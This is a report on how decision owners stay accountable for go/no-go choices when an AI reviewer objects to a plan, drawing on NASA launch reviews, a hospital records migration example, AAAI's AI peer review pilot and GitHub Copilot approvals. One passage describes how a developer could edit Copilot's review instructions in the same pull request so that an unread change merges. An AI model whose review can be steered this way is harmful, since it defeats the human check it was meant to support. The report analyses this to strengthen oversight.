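# Human accountability for go/no-go decisions when AI reviews the plan

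## The go/no-go decision and what an AI reviewer adds to it

A go/no-go decision is a choice, made at a set point, to proceed with a plan, hold it or stop it. Space agencies make one before a launch, and hospitals make one before switching to a new computer system. Funders make them about grants, armies about operations and software companies about releases. Colleagues, auditors or outside experts have traditionally examined the plan beforehand. Increasingly, organisations also use an AI reviewer, a tool that examines the plan and reports on it before the decision. The person who decides may then face an objection from the AI that she has little time to check, and she will have to answer afterwards for whether she followed it. People disagree about how much weight such an objection should have.

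NASA's Flight Readiness Review shows how a go/no-go decision works without AI. About two weeks before a launch, the teams meet, report on their parts of the mission and say "go" or "no-go". Usually everyone says go, because engineers have settled the technical questions beforehand. Kohut and Cohen (2013), in *Getting to "Yes"*, describe an exception, the shuttle mission STS-119, which needed three reviews in early 2009. On an earlier flight, a fragment had broken off a valve that regulates hydrogen flow, and nobody could yet tell how likely this was to happen again or whether a loose fragment would puncture a line. The second review ran for nearly fourteen hours. During it, Gene Grush took a phone call from a test site and told the room that the impact tests had mistakenly used particles of a softer material than the real fragments. The chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, spoke about how a delay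 would affect the schedule, which some people heard as pressure. He then gave the groups forty minutes to confer and polled them. Engineering and safety said no-go. Two weeks later, with a new way of inspecting the valves, the third review ended in go, and the shuttle flew safely.

A go/no-go decision is made at a fixed time, unlike ordinary management decisions, which people can postpone or make gradually. In its checklist *Assess Readiness for Go-Live*, the US General Services Administration tells teams that are moving to a new system to set measurable criteria in advance and to reach a preliminary decision 30 to 60 days before the switch. The decision also has one owner, who signs for it even if a hundred engineers are polled first. NASA's policy directive on launch vehicles assigns the certification of flight readiness to one senior official, who delegates it to a director, who delegates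 the signature to a programme manager. This report calls the person at the end of such a chain the decision owner, meaning the named person who has authority to say go or no-go and must answer for the decision afterwards. Finally, the action is hard to reverse. The GSA checklist calls for a contingency plan in case the team has to return to the old system, but going back is far harder than waiting would have been.

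### Findings, alternatives and objections

Suppose a hospital plans to move its patient records to a new system between Friday evening and Monday morning. The chief operating officer is responsible for the go/no-go decision, which she will make at noon on Thursday. Her staff track progress with a method that *Electronic medical record implementation in a large healthcare system* describes a real health system using. Each task gets a colour, and a unit counts as ready when more than 95% of its tasks are green. By Wednesday every unit has passed. That evening an AI reviewer with access to the plan, the staff rota and the trial-run logs delivers its report.

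According to one line of the report, 212 of the 48,000 medication orders in the trial run arrived in the new system without a dose. This is a finding, a specific claim about the plan that someone can check, in this case a pharmacist counting the orders in the log. The count may be right and the missing doses harmless, for instance if all 212 orders belong to dummy patients that the software team created for testing.

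The report also proposes an alternative: move the outpatient clinics this weekend and the wards three weeks later. The officer has to compare this with the original plan on cost, staffing and risk, which takes more than opening a log. The alternative may also have problems that no one has had time to look for. For example, a patient who went from a clinic to a ward during those three weeks would have records in two systems.

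Further down, the report recommends against starting on Friday until someone explains the missing doses, because nurses on the night shift would have nowhere else to look them up. This is an objection, meaning a finding offered as a reason not to proceed with the plan as it stands. It combines the count of 212 with a judgement about how much the count matters. The officer can accept the count and reject the judgement, perhaps because the wards will keep printed drug charts all weekend.

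A verdict is an output that settles the matter, so nobody weighs it further. An objection becomes a verdict if the hospital's software locks the migration for as long as the report shows an open objection, or if the officer simply signs whatever the report recommends. In either case, no person has decided whether the missing doses should stop the migration. A clean report also becomes a verdict if everyone takes it as permission. Whether an output is an objection or a verdict depends on what people do with it, so nobody can tell which it is from the report alone.

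A case much like the invented one occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), though with human reviewers. In *Electronic Health Records* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes VA's first switch to a new record system. In late September 2020, 17 critical and 361 high-severity test findings were still open, although VA's own test plan called for resolving them. GAO advised VA to delay until it had closed the critical findings and had closed or found workarounds for the rest. The objection was useful because it named the conditions that would remove it. VA went live in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October with no critical findings and 55 high-severity findings open. Users had accepted workarounds for 47 of the 55. GAO concluded that VA had followed its advice.

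The rollout still went badly. Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, told Congress that users at the first sites had reported problems with patient safety and reliability, and that VA halted nearly all further deployments in April 2023. VA spent the pause repairing the system at the five sites that already had it, which suggests how hard it is to undo a go-live. Four Michigan hospitals did not go live until 11 April 2026, as Pegouske (2026) reported in *History is Made as Michigan Sites Go-Live with EHR*. By August 2026, GAO had closed its two recommendations about test findings as implemented, but VA had not fully carried out any of the ten that GAO made in 2023 about user satisfaction, trouble tickets and independent assessment. An organisation can address every finding and still be wrong to go ahead, because the findings cover only what the reviewers looked for.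 An AI reviewer may add to the findings, but it does not remove that limit.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In everyday speech, people often use these words interchangeably. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that "accountability" has become a dustbin for good intentions, and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

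Bovens holds that an actor is accountable only if they could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. Otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. He also says transparency is not enough. If a hospital published its AI reviewer's full report, nobody would yet be accountable for the switch, because publication does not oblige anyone in particular to face questions.

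Responsibility for a task is narrower than accountability for the decision. The hospital's database engineer is responsible for copying the medication orders correctly, and the AI reviewer has the task of examining the trial run. Neither decides whether the switch goes ahead. If it goes wrong, the hospital's board will ask the chief operating officer to explain, and part of her explanation will be that the tool reported no problem. The board can then ask why she relied on the tool. It can't usefully ask the tool that question, or punish the tool by dismissing it.

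Legal liability means being exposed to a court order to pay or to a penalty. Bovens lists civil remedies and penal sanctions among the possible consequences of accountability, so the two partly overlap. The board might remove the officer for a reckless decision that harmed no one, in which case no patient would have a claim. Or a patient might win damages from the hospital while the board finds that the officer decided sensibly given what she knew. To judge that, the board needs to know what she knew. A decision record, written before anyone acts, serves this purpose by setting out the evidence, the objections, the answers to them and who decided.

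### Formal and real authority

The officer has the right to decide, but her judgement may not determine the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In the paper's examples, shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely control, the board often defers to the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

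Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal can investigate too, at a cost in time and effort. Let *E* be the probability that she learns enough to judge the projects for herself, and *e* the probability that the agent does. When she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. When she isn't and the agent is, she takes the agent's recommendation, which is worth *αB* to her on average; *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the agent's preferred project serves her. When neither knows anything, they do nothing. If *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort, she can expect

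*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The agent has real authority in the case described by the middle term, which has probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. Suppose the hospital's officer has a 20% chance of mastering the migration plan herself by Thursday noon, and her adviser has a 90% chance. Then the adviser's recommendation determines the decision 72% of the time, even though the officer keeps full power to overrule it. She follows the recommendation because she knows less than the adviser and would probably make a worse choice herself.

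In the model, her gain from a little more effort to inform herself is (1 − *αe*)·*B*, which shrinks as the adviser gets better. With *α* at 0.9, the gain is 0.55*B* if the adviser is informed half the time, but only 0.19*B* if the adviser is informed 90% of the time. A good adviser therefore acquires real authority both by knowing more and because the person in charge sensibly stops looking. Aghion and Tirole add overload and urgency as further causes, and note that a superior who waits for the report before starting her own inquiry may run out of time and have to accept it. An officer who first opens the migration plan on Wednesday night, with the AI reviewer's report beside it, is in that position.

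The model only partly fits AI. Much of the paper concerns how superiors encourage subordinates to take initiative, sometimes by deliberately giving up control, and software needs no such encouragement. The principal's side of the model still applies, where the incentive to check falls as the adviser improves. Aghion and Tirole take *α* as given, but a hospital with a new AI reviewer would have to guess it. A vendor that fears blame for missed problems may tune its tool to object more often than the hospital would want. The officer would find this out only by checking objections, which the model predicts she will do less.

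Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify immediately and at no cost, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. The finding that 212 doses are missing is close to hard information, while "Do not proceed" without reasons is soft. Hard information from an adviser lets the principal see what a proposal is worth to her, which is a good reason to ask an AI reviewer for findings before recommendations.

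An adviser can also influence a decision before making any recommendation, by supplying the options. In *Losing the Loop*, an opinion essay on military command, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that once AI systems rank courses of action, the framing begins to shape a commander's perception before she deliberates. The essay gives no measurements, but the same effect is plausible at the hospital. After reading the report, the officer may choose between this weekend and the split move without ever considering a plain two-month postponement.

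### Automation bias and its opposite

Deferring to a better-informed adviser can be reasonable, as the model shows. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The officer shows this bias if she cancels the weekend over 212 missing doses when one call to the pharmacy would have revealed that they belonged to dummy patients. She also shows it if she goes ahead because the report is clean, even though the night staff are telling her that the new screens freeze.

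The opposite error is to dismiss sound advice because it comes from a machine, or because the machine has been wrong before. An officer who has received forty trivial objections this year may dismiss the forty-first, even though it is real. To others this can look like independent judgment, and counting how often she overrules the AI reviewer wouldn't show whether she is sceptical or has stopped reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls the state between the two errors "appropriate reliance", in which people step in when the output is wrong and trust it when the system works well. That is a good goal, but the officer doesn't yet know whether the output is right when she has to decide.

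### What the decision owner can do

She has four ways to respond to the objection about missing doses. She can accept it and call off the weekend, or hold the plan until someone has explained the doses. She can modify the plan, for example by moving everything except medication orders. She can override the objection, which means deciding against the AI reviewer's output, and go ahead on Friday with printed drug charts on every ward. Or she can ask for more information by having a pharmacist check the log, having the software team repeat the trial run, or putting the question to the vendor. The no-go at the second STS-119 review was in effect a request for more information, which two more weeks of work provided.

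Gaube and colleagues give a broader list because they consider the oversight of AI systems in general. Their overseers can correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, override the system or do nothing. At a go/no-go point, the effect of doing nothing depends on the default, so an organisation that hasn't set one leaves part of the decision to chance. If the migration starts on Friday unless someone stops it, the officer overrides the objection by doing nothing, but if it needs her signature to start, she accepts the objection by doing nothing.

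Having the options on paper doesn't mean the officer can use them. Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for stepping in. One is capability, which covers formal permission, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with others who share the job. The other is feasibility, which depends on how much effort, money and time the intervention takes. By Thursday noon the hospital may have cancelled clinics, booked three hundred extra shifts and flown in the vendor's staff. The officer can still say no-go, but undoing these preparations would take effort, money and time that might not have been needed a week earlier. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". A late report from an AI reviewer can put a decision owner in this position, however accurate it is.

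### Four views

There are four main positions on how much force an AI reviewer's objection should have. In the most familiar, the reviewer only advises, and a named person decides and answers for the result. In a stricter one, an objection pauses the plan until someone answers it or the reviewer withdraws it, but a person still makes the final decision. Others would make the AI's judgement binding wherever its record is better than that of the people who would otherwise decide. Still others distrust the human's final say altogether, because the person can end up merely approving a choice the software has already made. Critics have raised this worry about the cancelled US humanities grants.

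## First view: the AI advises and a named person decides

On the advisory view, the hospital's chief operating officer should treat the objection about missing doses as she would a warning from a competent colleague who has no vote. It is evidence that the plan is flawed, and its strength depends on how often the tool is right. But the decision also depends on how bad a flawed switch would be compared with a needless delay. She has to make that judgement herself because she will have to defend it to the board.

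### From an objection to a decision

Suppose an organisation puts 1,000 plans through an AI reviewer, and 100 of them contain a serious flaw. The reviewer flags 80 of the flawed plans and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Only 80 of its 260 flags are correct, so a flagged plan has a 31% chance of containing a serious flaw, even though the reviewer catches 80% of the flawed plans and wrongly flags only 20% of the sound ones. Of the 740 plans it doesn't flag, 20 are flawed, or 2.7%.

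The 31% is low because sound plans outnumber flawed ones nine to one. Before the review, the odds that a plan is flawed are 1 to 9. The reviewer is four times as likely to object to a flawed plan as to a sound one, so an objection raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. If the officer had good grounds to think her plan unusually safe, with a 1% chance of a flaw, the same objection would raise that chance to about 4%. If her night staff had already convinced her that the chance was 40%, it would rise to 73%. Two sensible people who start with different estimates can therefore hold very different beliefs after reading the same objection.

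Then come the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is flawed, *L* the loss from proceeding with a flawed plan, and *D* the cost of stopping a sound one. Going ahead costs *p·L* on average and stopping costs (1 − *p*)·*D*. She should hold the plan when going ahead has the higher expected cost, which works out as

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If a flawed switch of patient records would do ten times as much damage as a needless delay, then *L* = 10*D* and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Given an objection, the chance of a flaw is 31%, so she should hold. Now suppose the plan is to replace the hospital's room-booking software, and staff could restore the old program in a morning. A flawed launch would do about as much damage as a needless delay, so *L* = *D* and the threshold is 50%. She should then go ahead despite the same objection.

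Adding up the losses over all 1,000 plans, in units of *D*, shows how much this matters:

| Rule | *L* = 10*D* | *L* = *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with every plan | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stop every plan | 900 | 900 |
| Stop the plans that draw an objection | 380 | 200 |

Obeying the reviewer is easily the best of these rules when flaws do serious harm, but it leads to twice the loss of ignoring the reviewer when they do little. It would therefore make sense for an organisation's software to stop every plan with an open objection if the plans concern patient records, but not if they concern room bookings.

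With these error rates, the reviewer's output should change the decision only if *L* is between 2.25 and 36 times *D*. Below that range, even a plan with an objection is worth the risk. Above it, even a plan with a clean report is too dangerous, because a 2.7% chance of disaster is still too high. At *L* = 10*D*, the officer should hold an average plan without a review, since its 10% chance of disaster is above the threshold, but a clean report makes it reasonable to go ahead.

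So far the officer has had to decide at once, but often she can have an objection checked first. Suppose a pharmacist could tell with certainty whether each objection was sound. At *L* = 10*D*, checking all 260 objections would prevent 180 needless stops, which is worthwhile if the loss from each check is less than 0.69*D*. At *L* = *D*, checking would catch 80 flawed plans that she would otherwise have launched, so each check is worth up to 0.31*D*. An objection can therefore be useful even when obeying it without checking would be a mistake. Real checks are imperfect, and experiments are needed to measure how well people tell sound objections from false ones.

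### Five reviewers instead of one

AI reviews cost little, so an organisation may want to run several. If it runs five independent checks, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, and stops any plan that at least one check flags, a sound plan has only a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of getting through. The other 67% of sound plans, about 605 of the 900, are flagged. If each check also catches 80% of flaws, the five together miss almost none. But the chance that a flagged plan is actually flawed drops from 31% with one check to 14% with five, because false alarms increase faster than correct ones.

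The "any objection" rule discards a lot of information by ignoring how many checks object. If all five checks look for the same flaws and only one objects, the chance of a flaw is under 0.2%, far below the initial 10%, because the four checks that didn't object outweigh the one that did. With three objections the chance is 31%, and with four it is 88%. The result would be different if one check examined security and another examined cost, because a lack of objection from the cost check wouldn't be evidence against a security flaw.

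Five tools that run on the same language model are also unlikely to be independent. They probably share blind spots and false alarms, so five objections from them may be little more evidence than one. This is a decent argument for having a person count the objections, because someone has to notice when some of them are the same objection in different words.

### Who sets the stakes

A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why a person is needed, since the tool could compare the 31% with the threshold by itself once someone had entered *L* and *D*.

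But most of the judgments people would dispute go into the ratio. For the hospital, *L* includes injuries to patients who get the wrong dose, and *D* includes harm to patients whose operations would be delayed. Reasonable people could put the ratio at 3 or at 30. If the vendor ships the tool with a default of 10, it has made a large part of the decision without knowing the hospital. The officer, unlike a default setting, can explain to the board why she accepted a 4% risk to patients on the wards.

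This reply works best for rare decisions with unusual stakes. It is weaker when the same choice recurs thousands of times, because a person could set the ratio once, in writing, and be held accountable for it afterwards.

### A brigade staff that kept the choice for itself

Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), three captains on the staff of a US Army brigade, describe an advisory arrangement in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They recount how the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Much of the work was clerical. For example, the plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later a tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order.

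The tools also helped the staff test the plan. The brigade's executive officer had one of them generate pointed questions, such as what would happen to the plan for supporting fire if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. He then took the questions to the meeting where the staff coordinate their parts of the operation. Such a question is milder than an objection, because it comes with no recommendation and the answer may be that nothing is wrong, but the staff at the meeting still have to find the answer.

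According to Lajeunesse and colleagues, the plans officer worked out the courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses, by hand with the commander and the operations officer. The brigade also kept AI out of accepting risk, authorising fire and signing orders.

The tools made mistakes that could have killed people in a real operation. They produced wrong unit names, reversed the lines that mark stages of an advance, invented plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order, and miscalculated travel times by thirty to sixty minutes. The staff's section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to trust anything they had not checked. The captains credit training and discipline rather than luck. They may be right, but other errors may have gone unnoticed. They also recommend that a brigade name a validator for each type of document before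 it adopts such tools. This is sensible, because when the whole staff is responsible for checking, everyone can easily assume someone else did it.

This is the participants' own account, with no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same staff would have done without AI. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, agrees on the main points in a press call transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). He said AI had helped attack the staff's chosen course of action on paper, and that the time it saved elsewhere went into wargaming, which took a little over four hours on average. The accounts differ on small details. The captains report sending the battalions a warning order within an hour of hearing from division, while Bell said it took under half an hour.

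Bell and the captains give different reasons for keeping AI away from courses of action. Bell said that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space, an objection about ability that better models could make obsolete. The captains also say that the work takes imagination and a feel for terrain, but for the commander's own decisions they appeal to responsibility, which they think an officer can't delegate to a machine however good it becomes. Bell said much the same about the commander's intent, which states the operation's purpose: "That is my responsibility." Only the appeal to responsibility supports the advisory view in the long run. Breaking Defense's headline, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), goes further than Bell did, since he called AI extremely helpful for analysing the mission.

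An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College compared a staff of fourteen students with two students using AI agents, Small Wars Journal reports. The AI sped up the text-heavy work, but people still had to check that the results were realistic and make the final judgement. The task was mission analysis, the step at which a staff works out what its orders require. No plan exists yet at that step, so the experiment provides little evidence about objections to plans.

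### Peer review without scores

Academic conferences make thousands of small go/no-go decisions when they accept or reject papers. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, alongside at least two human reviews. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI promised that the AI reviews would contain no scores, ratings or recommendations and that people would make every decision. Authors could rebut the AI review, and the human reviewers could take the rebuttal into account, but the tool would not revise its review.

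*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the system ran this way. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 in stages to examine a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar each.

In the survey that followed, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. People rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for making technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed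 points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

This fits the advisory view well, in which the tool finds errors and people decide how much they matter. But respondents chose whether to answer, and people with strong feelings about AI reviewing, in either direction, were probably more likely to do so. Of 5,834 responses, only 2,009 concerned AI reviews, and 1,434 of those came from members of a committee of more than 28,000.

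The pilot also shows how hard it is to get the numbers that the arithmetic needs. Biswas and colleagues built a test in which one language model planted 783 errors in published papers and a second judged whether the AI review had caught each one. The full system caught 64% of the errors, against 43% for a single prompt, but the result comes without a false-alarm rate. Without that rate, a committee member can't tell how likely an AI objection is to be right. Suppose one paper in ten contained such an error. An objection would have a 59% chance of identifying a real error if the system raised false alarms on 5% of sound papers, but only a 12% chance if it raised them on half.

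The instructions required every review to include a detailed list of weaknesses, even for a good paper, so in one sense the false-alarm rate was 100%. Committee members couldn't judge a paper by whether it had a list, and had to read and assess each point. Leaving out the scores probably helped, because members could have used a score to skip that work.

AAAI was less clear about who answers for a mistake. It answered the question of who is responsible when an AI review is wrong by saying that humans make all the decisions, and it assigned senior committee members to remove harmful content. But three ranks of people contribute to each acceptance decision. An author whose paper was rejected because a reviewer believed a false claim in the AI review would have trouble finding the one person who should explain the mistake, and the advisory view depends on there being such a person.

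### Code review and the right to approve

Programmers use GitHub to store code and propose changes to it. A proposed change, called a pull request, usually goes through review before someone merges it into the main version. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can be one of the reviewers. A single change often has lower stakes than a decision in a hospital or on a battlefield, and people can usually undo it, but there are clear written rules about how much Copilot's review counts.

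On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a change needs. The option is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Even where they leave it off, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, a training page from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, is now out of date because it says that Copilot's role is advisory and that it neither approves nor rejects changes.

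Copilot can't block a change the way a human reviewer can. A human reviewer on GitHub can comment, approve, or request changes, and requesting changes is how a reviewer formally objects. By default Copilot only comments, and it grades each comment high, medium or low in severity. GitHub's documentation describes a setting for approvals but none that would let Copilot request changes.

So an organisation that turns approvals on lets the tool's "go" count as an approval, while its "no-go" remains advice. Given the arithmetic, this is a strange choice, because in the worked example a clean report still leaves a 2.7% chance of a flaw. That risk is acceptable when a mistake would do little harm, but too high when it would do a great deal. Administrators can allow for this by restricting approvals by file, for instance by excluding code that handles payments. But if a repository requires one approval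 and Copilot supplies it, no human reviewer needs to have read the change. The tool's role is then no longer advisory for that change, even though it has never stopped anything.

Teams can give Copilot written instructions about what to look for, and it reads them from the branch that contains the proposed changes. A developer could therefore alter those instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is about to review. While a person makes the decision, the worst result is probably a misleading comment, but once Copilot's approval counts, the developer could merge a change that no one else has looked at.

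Developers also can't correct Copilot by replying to its comments, because it has no access to the replies. An explanation of why a warning is mistaken can help only other people. When Copilot reviews a change again, it may repeat points that developers have already dismissed.

### Is an adviser without power ignored?

The main criticism of the advisory view is that busy people will ignore a reviewer that can't stop anything. Some numbers seem to support this. At AAAI, only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source GitHub projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Of the conversations started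 by an AI reviewer, 85% to 87% ended after its first comment.

The AAAI figure of 13.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could reflect neglect or good judgement. A review gives the reader no reason to change her evaluation if it agrees with her or lists only small faults in a good paper. In the worked example, a decision owner for whom *L* = 5*D* would go ahead with an average plan and stop one that drew an objection, so the reviewer would change her mind about 26% of plans. If *L* = *D*, it should not change her mind about any of them, however carefully she read. Telling neglect from good judgement would require knowing whether the right evaluations changed, which the survey did not cover.

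The gap on GitHub is harder to dismiss, though lack of power is only one possible cause. Human reviewers may know the project better and make better suggestions. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI suggestions developers adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity, so some of the developers' reluctance may have been justified. Human reviewers can also often withhold approval, which makes their suggestions harder to ignore. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary the AI reviewer's authority. Its data also end in November 2025, and newer models may make better suggestions.

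*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), another large study, appears to contradict Zhong and colleagues, mostly because the two studies count different things. It collected AI review comments from popular Python projects. Of 53,086 comments, people had marked 37,512 (71%) as resolved or written that they had dealt with them. Zhong and colleagues looked for suggestions that survived into the merged code. On GitHub, "resolved" means only that someone closed the discussion, which a developer can do even if they think the comment is nonsense. The 71% shows that people usually handled the comments in some way, but not that they fixed the code.

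Cynthia and colleagues also examined the replies to 470 of the comments that developers left unresolved. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong and that the developer had chosen the design on purpose. Both are good reasons to override a reviewer, and they suggest that these developers had read the comment and thought about it. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. The other 14,596 make up about a quarter of all the comments in the study, and nobody can say whether developers judged them mistaken, fixed the problem without replying or never read them.

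So people do sometimes listen to an adviser without power, and how the advice is presented seems to matter. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long, complicated ones were less likely. A developer can quickly inspect a specific change but can also easily accept it without inspecting it, so a high acceptance rate would not prove that people were checking. At Fort Polk, the AI's questions reached the people who could act on them because the executive officer brought them to the meeting himself. The tool needed no authority for this, but a senior person had to think the questions were worth everyone's time.

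The criticism is right that the officer can too easily leave an objection unanswered. If she goes ahead on Friday without mentioning the missing doses, the board can't later tell whether she considered the objection and overrode it or never read the report. An organisation can fix this without giving the tool any power by requiring her to answer the objection in the decision record. A stricter rule would hold the plan until she had answered. In August 2026, GitHub began letting developers give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment (GitHub, 2026). The reason is optional, but a team could require one before anyone closes a high-severity comment.

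## Second view: an objection should hold the plan until someone answers it

On the second view, the hospital can't start moving its patient records on Friday unless someone has answered the objection about missing doses, for example by showing that all 212 orders belong to dummy patients. The chief operating officer still makes the decision, and she may well approve the move after reading the answer.

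This view rests on how people behave under pressure. By Thursday noon, calling off the weekend would immediately cause the officer serious trouble, while ignoring one line of a report would do her no harm unless something went wrong later. She is most likely to ignore it when the schedule is tight, which is also when her staff are most likely to have made mistakes. If the plan can't proceed until someone answers the objection, her easiest option is to send a pharmacist to check the log.

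### Six grades of force

An organisation has more choices than advice and veto. The hospital could adopt any of these rules, listed from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | What has to happen before the migration starts |
|---|---|
| Displayed | Nothing. The objection simply appears in the report. |
| Acknowledged | The officer clicks to confirm that she has seen it. |
| Answered in writing | She writes why the missing doses don't matter, or what she has changed. |
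| Escalated | A second person, such as the chief pharmacist, considers the objection before she decides. |
| Held until cleared | A named person checks the answer and clears the objection. |
| Blocked with no override | Staff change the plan until the tool no longer objects. |

People who take the second view want at least a written answer to an objection, and they want escalation or a hold when a mistake would do serious harm. They reject a block with no override, because that would turn the objection into a verdict. Someone who thinks the AI should only advise can also accept a written answer, so the two views overlap on that point.

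Medicine has its own names for parts of this scale, because hospital ordering systems have long displayed warnings about prescriptions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, describes a soft stop as a warning that usually requires only an acknowledgement. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it. This definition combines two very different rules, an absolute block on a prescription and a block that a phone call can lift.

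The strength of a hold also depends on what counts as an answer. The officer might accept the count of 212 but point to the printed drug charts on every ward. Or she might write that some nurses will have to look for a dose on paper, and that she accepts this risk. The board could question her about either answer. "Noted, proceeding" would give the board little to question, and a hold that can be cleared with those words is no stronger than one that can be cleared with a click. The opposite mistake is to let only the AI reviewer clear its own objection. With a tool like GitHub's Copilot, which can't read replies, even a correct answer might never end the hold.

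### One "no-go" holds the launch

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about control over advanced AI, points to the poll before a rocket launch. Someone asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch: "Nobody has to win the argument." The paper compares this with the cord on a Toyota production line. Any worker can pull it to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for doing so.

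The poll puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. A station that says "go" is vouching for its part of the vehicle, usually after weeks of tests, while one that says "no-go" needs only a serious doubt that it can't yet resolve. For example, the groups that said no-go at the second STS-119 review had not proved that the valves were dangerous.

The rule works partly because people rarely say no-go, which is a reason not to give an AI reviewer a place in the poll. An engineer who stops a launch in front of her colleagues will have to explain herself if the problem turns out to be trivial. An AI reviewer has no reputation to lose and can produce objections easily. In the earlier worked example, five independent checks, any one of which could stop a plan, would hold two thirds of the sound plans.

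A hospital could keep most of the benefit by limiting which objections can hold a plan. It might require each objection to include a finding that someone can check, a serious possible harm and a statement of what would resolve it. The missing doses would qualify if the report asked for a pharmacist's check of the log, but a general remark that the schedule looks ambitious would not. GAO's advice to the Department of Veterans Affairs had the required form.

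### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger was due to fly, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Thiokol's engineers were worried that the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints, might respond too slowly in the cold. They recommended against launching with the seals below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C).

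The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony about what followed. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

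Lund told the Commission that in earlier reviews he had always had to defend the claim that the boosters were ready. That evening he felt he had to show that they weren't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly also said the meeting reversed the usual position. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals didn't fail, so the engineers could not have proved that all of them would.

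The evidence was mixed, so the burden of proof decided the outcome. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Commission that after a private discussion his company called the effect of temperature inconclusive and therefore recommended a launch. Under the usual rule, an inconclusive result would have been a reason to wait. Requiring proof of failure amounts to launching unless the chance of disaster is close to 100%. Weighing the loss of a crew against a delay would put the threshold for stopping the launch at a few per cent or less.

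NASA's managers had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. It was reasonable to challenge Boisjoly, because soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75 °F, and he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. But he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back, and a hold would have given NASA and Thiokol a pressing reason to obtain it.

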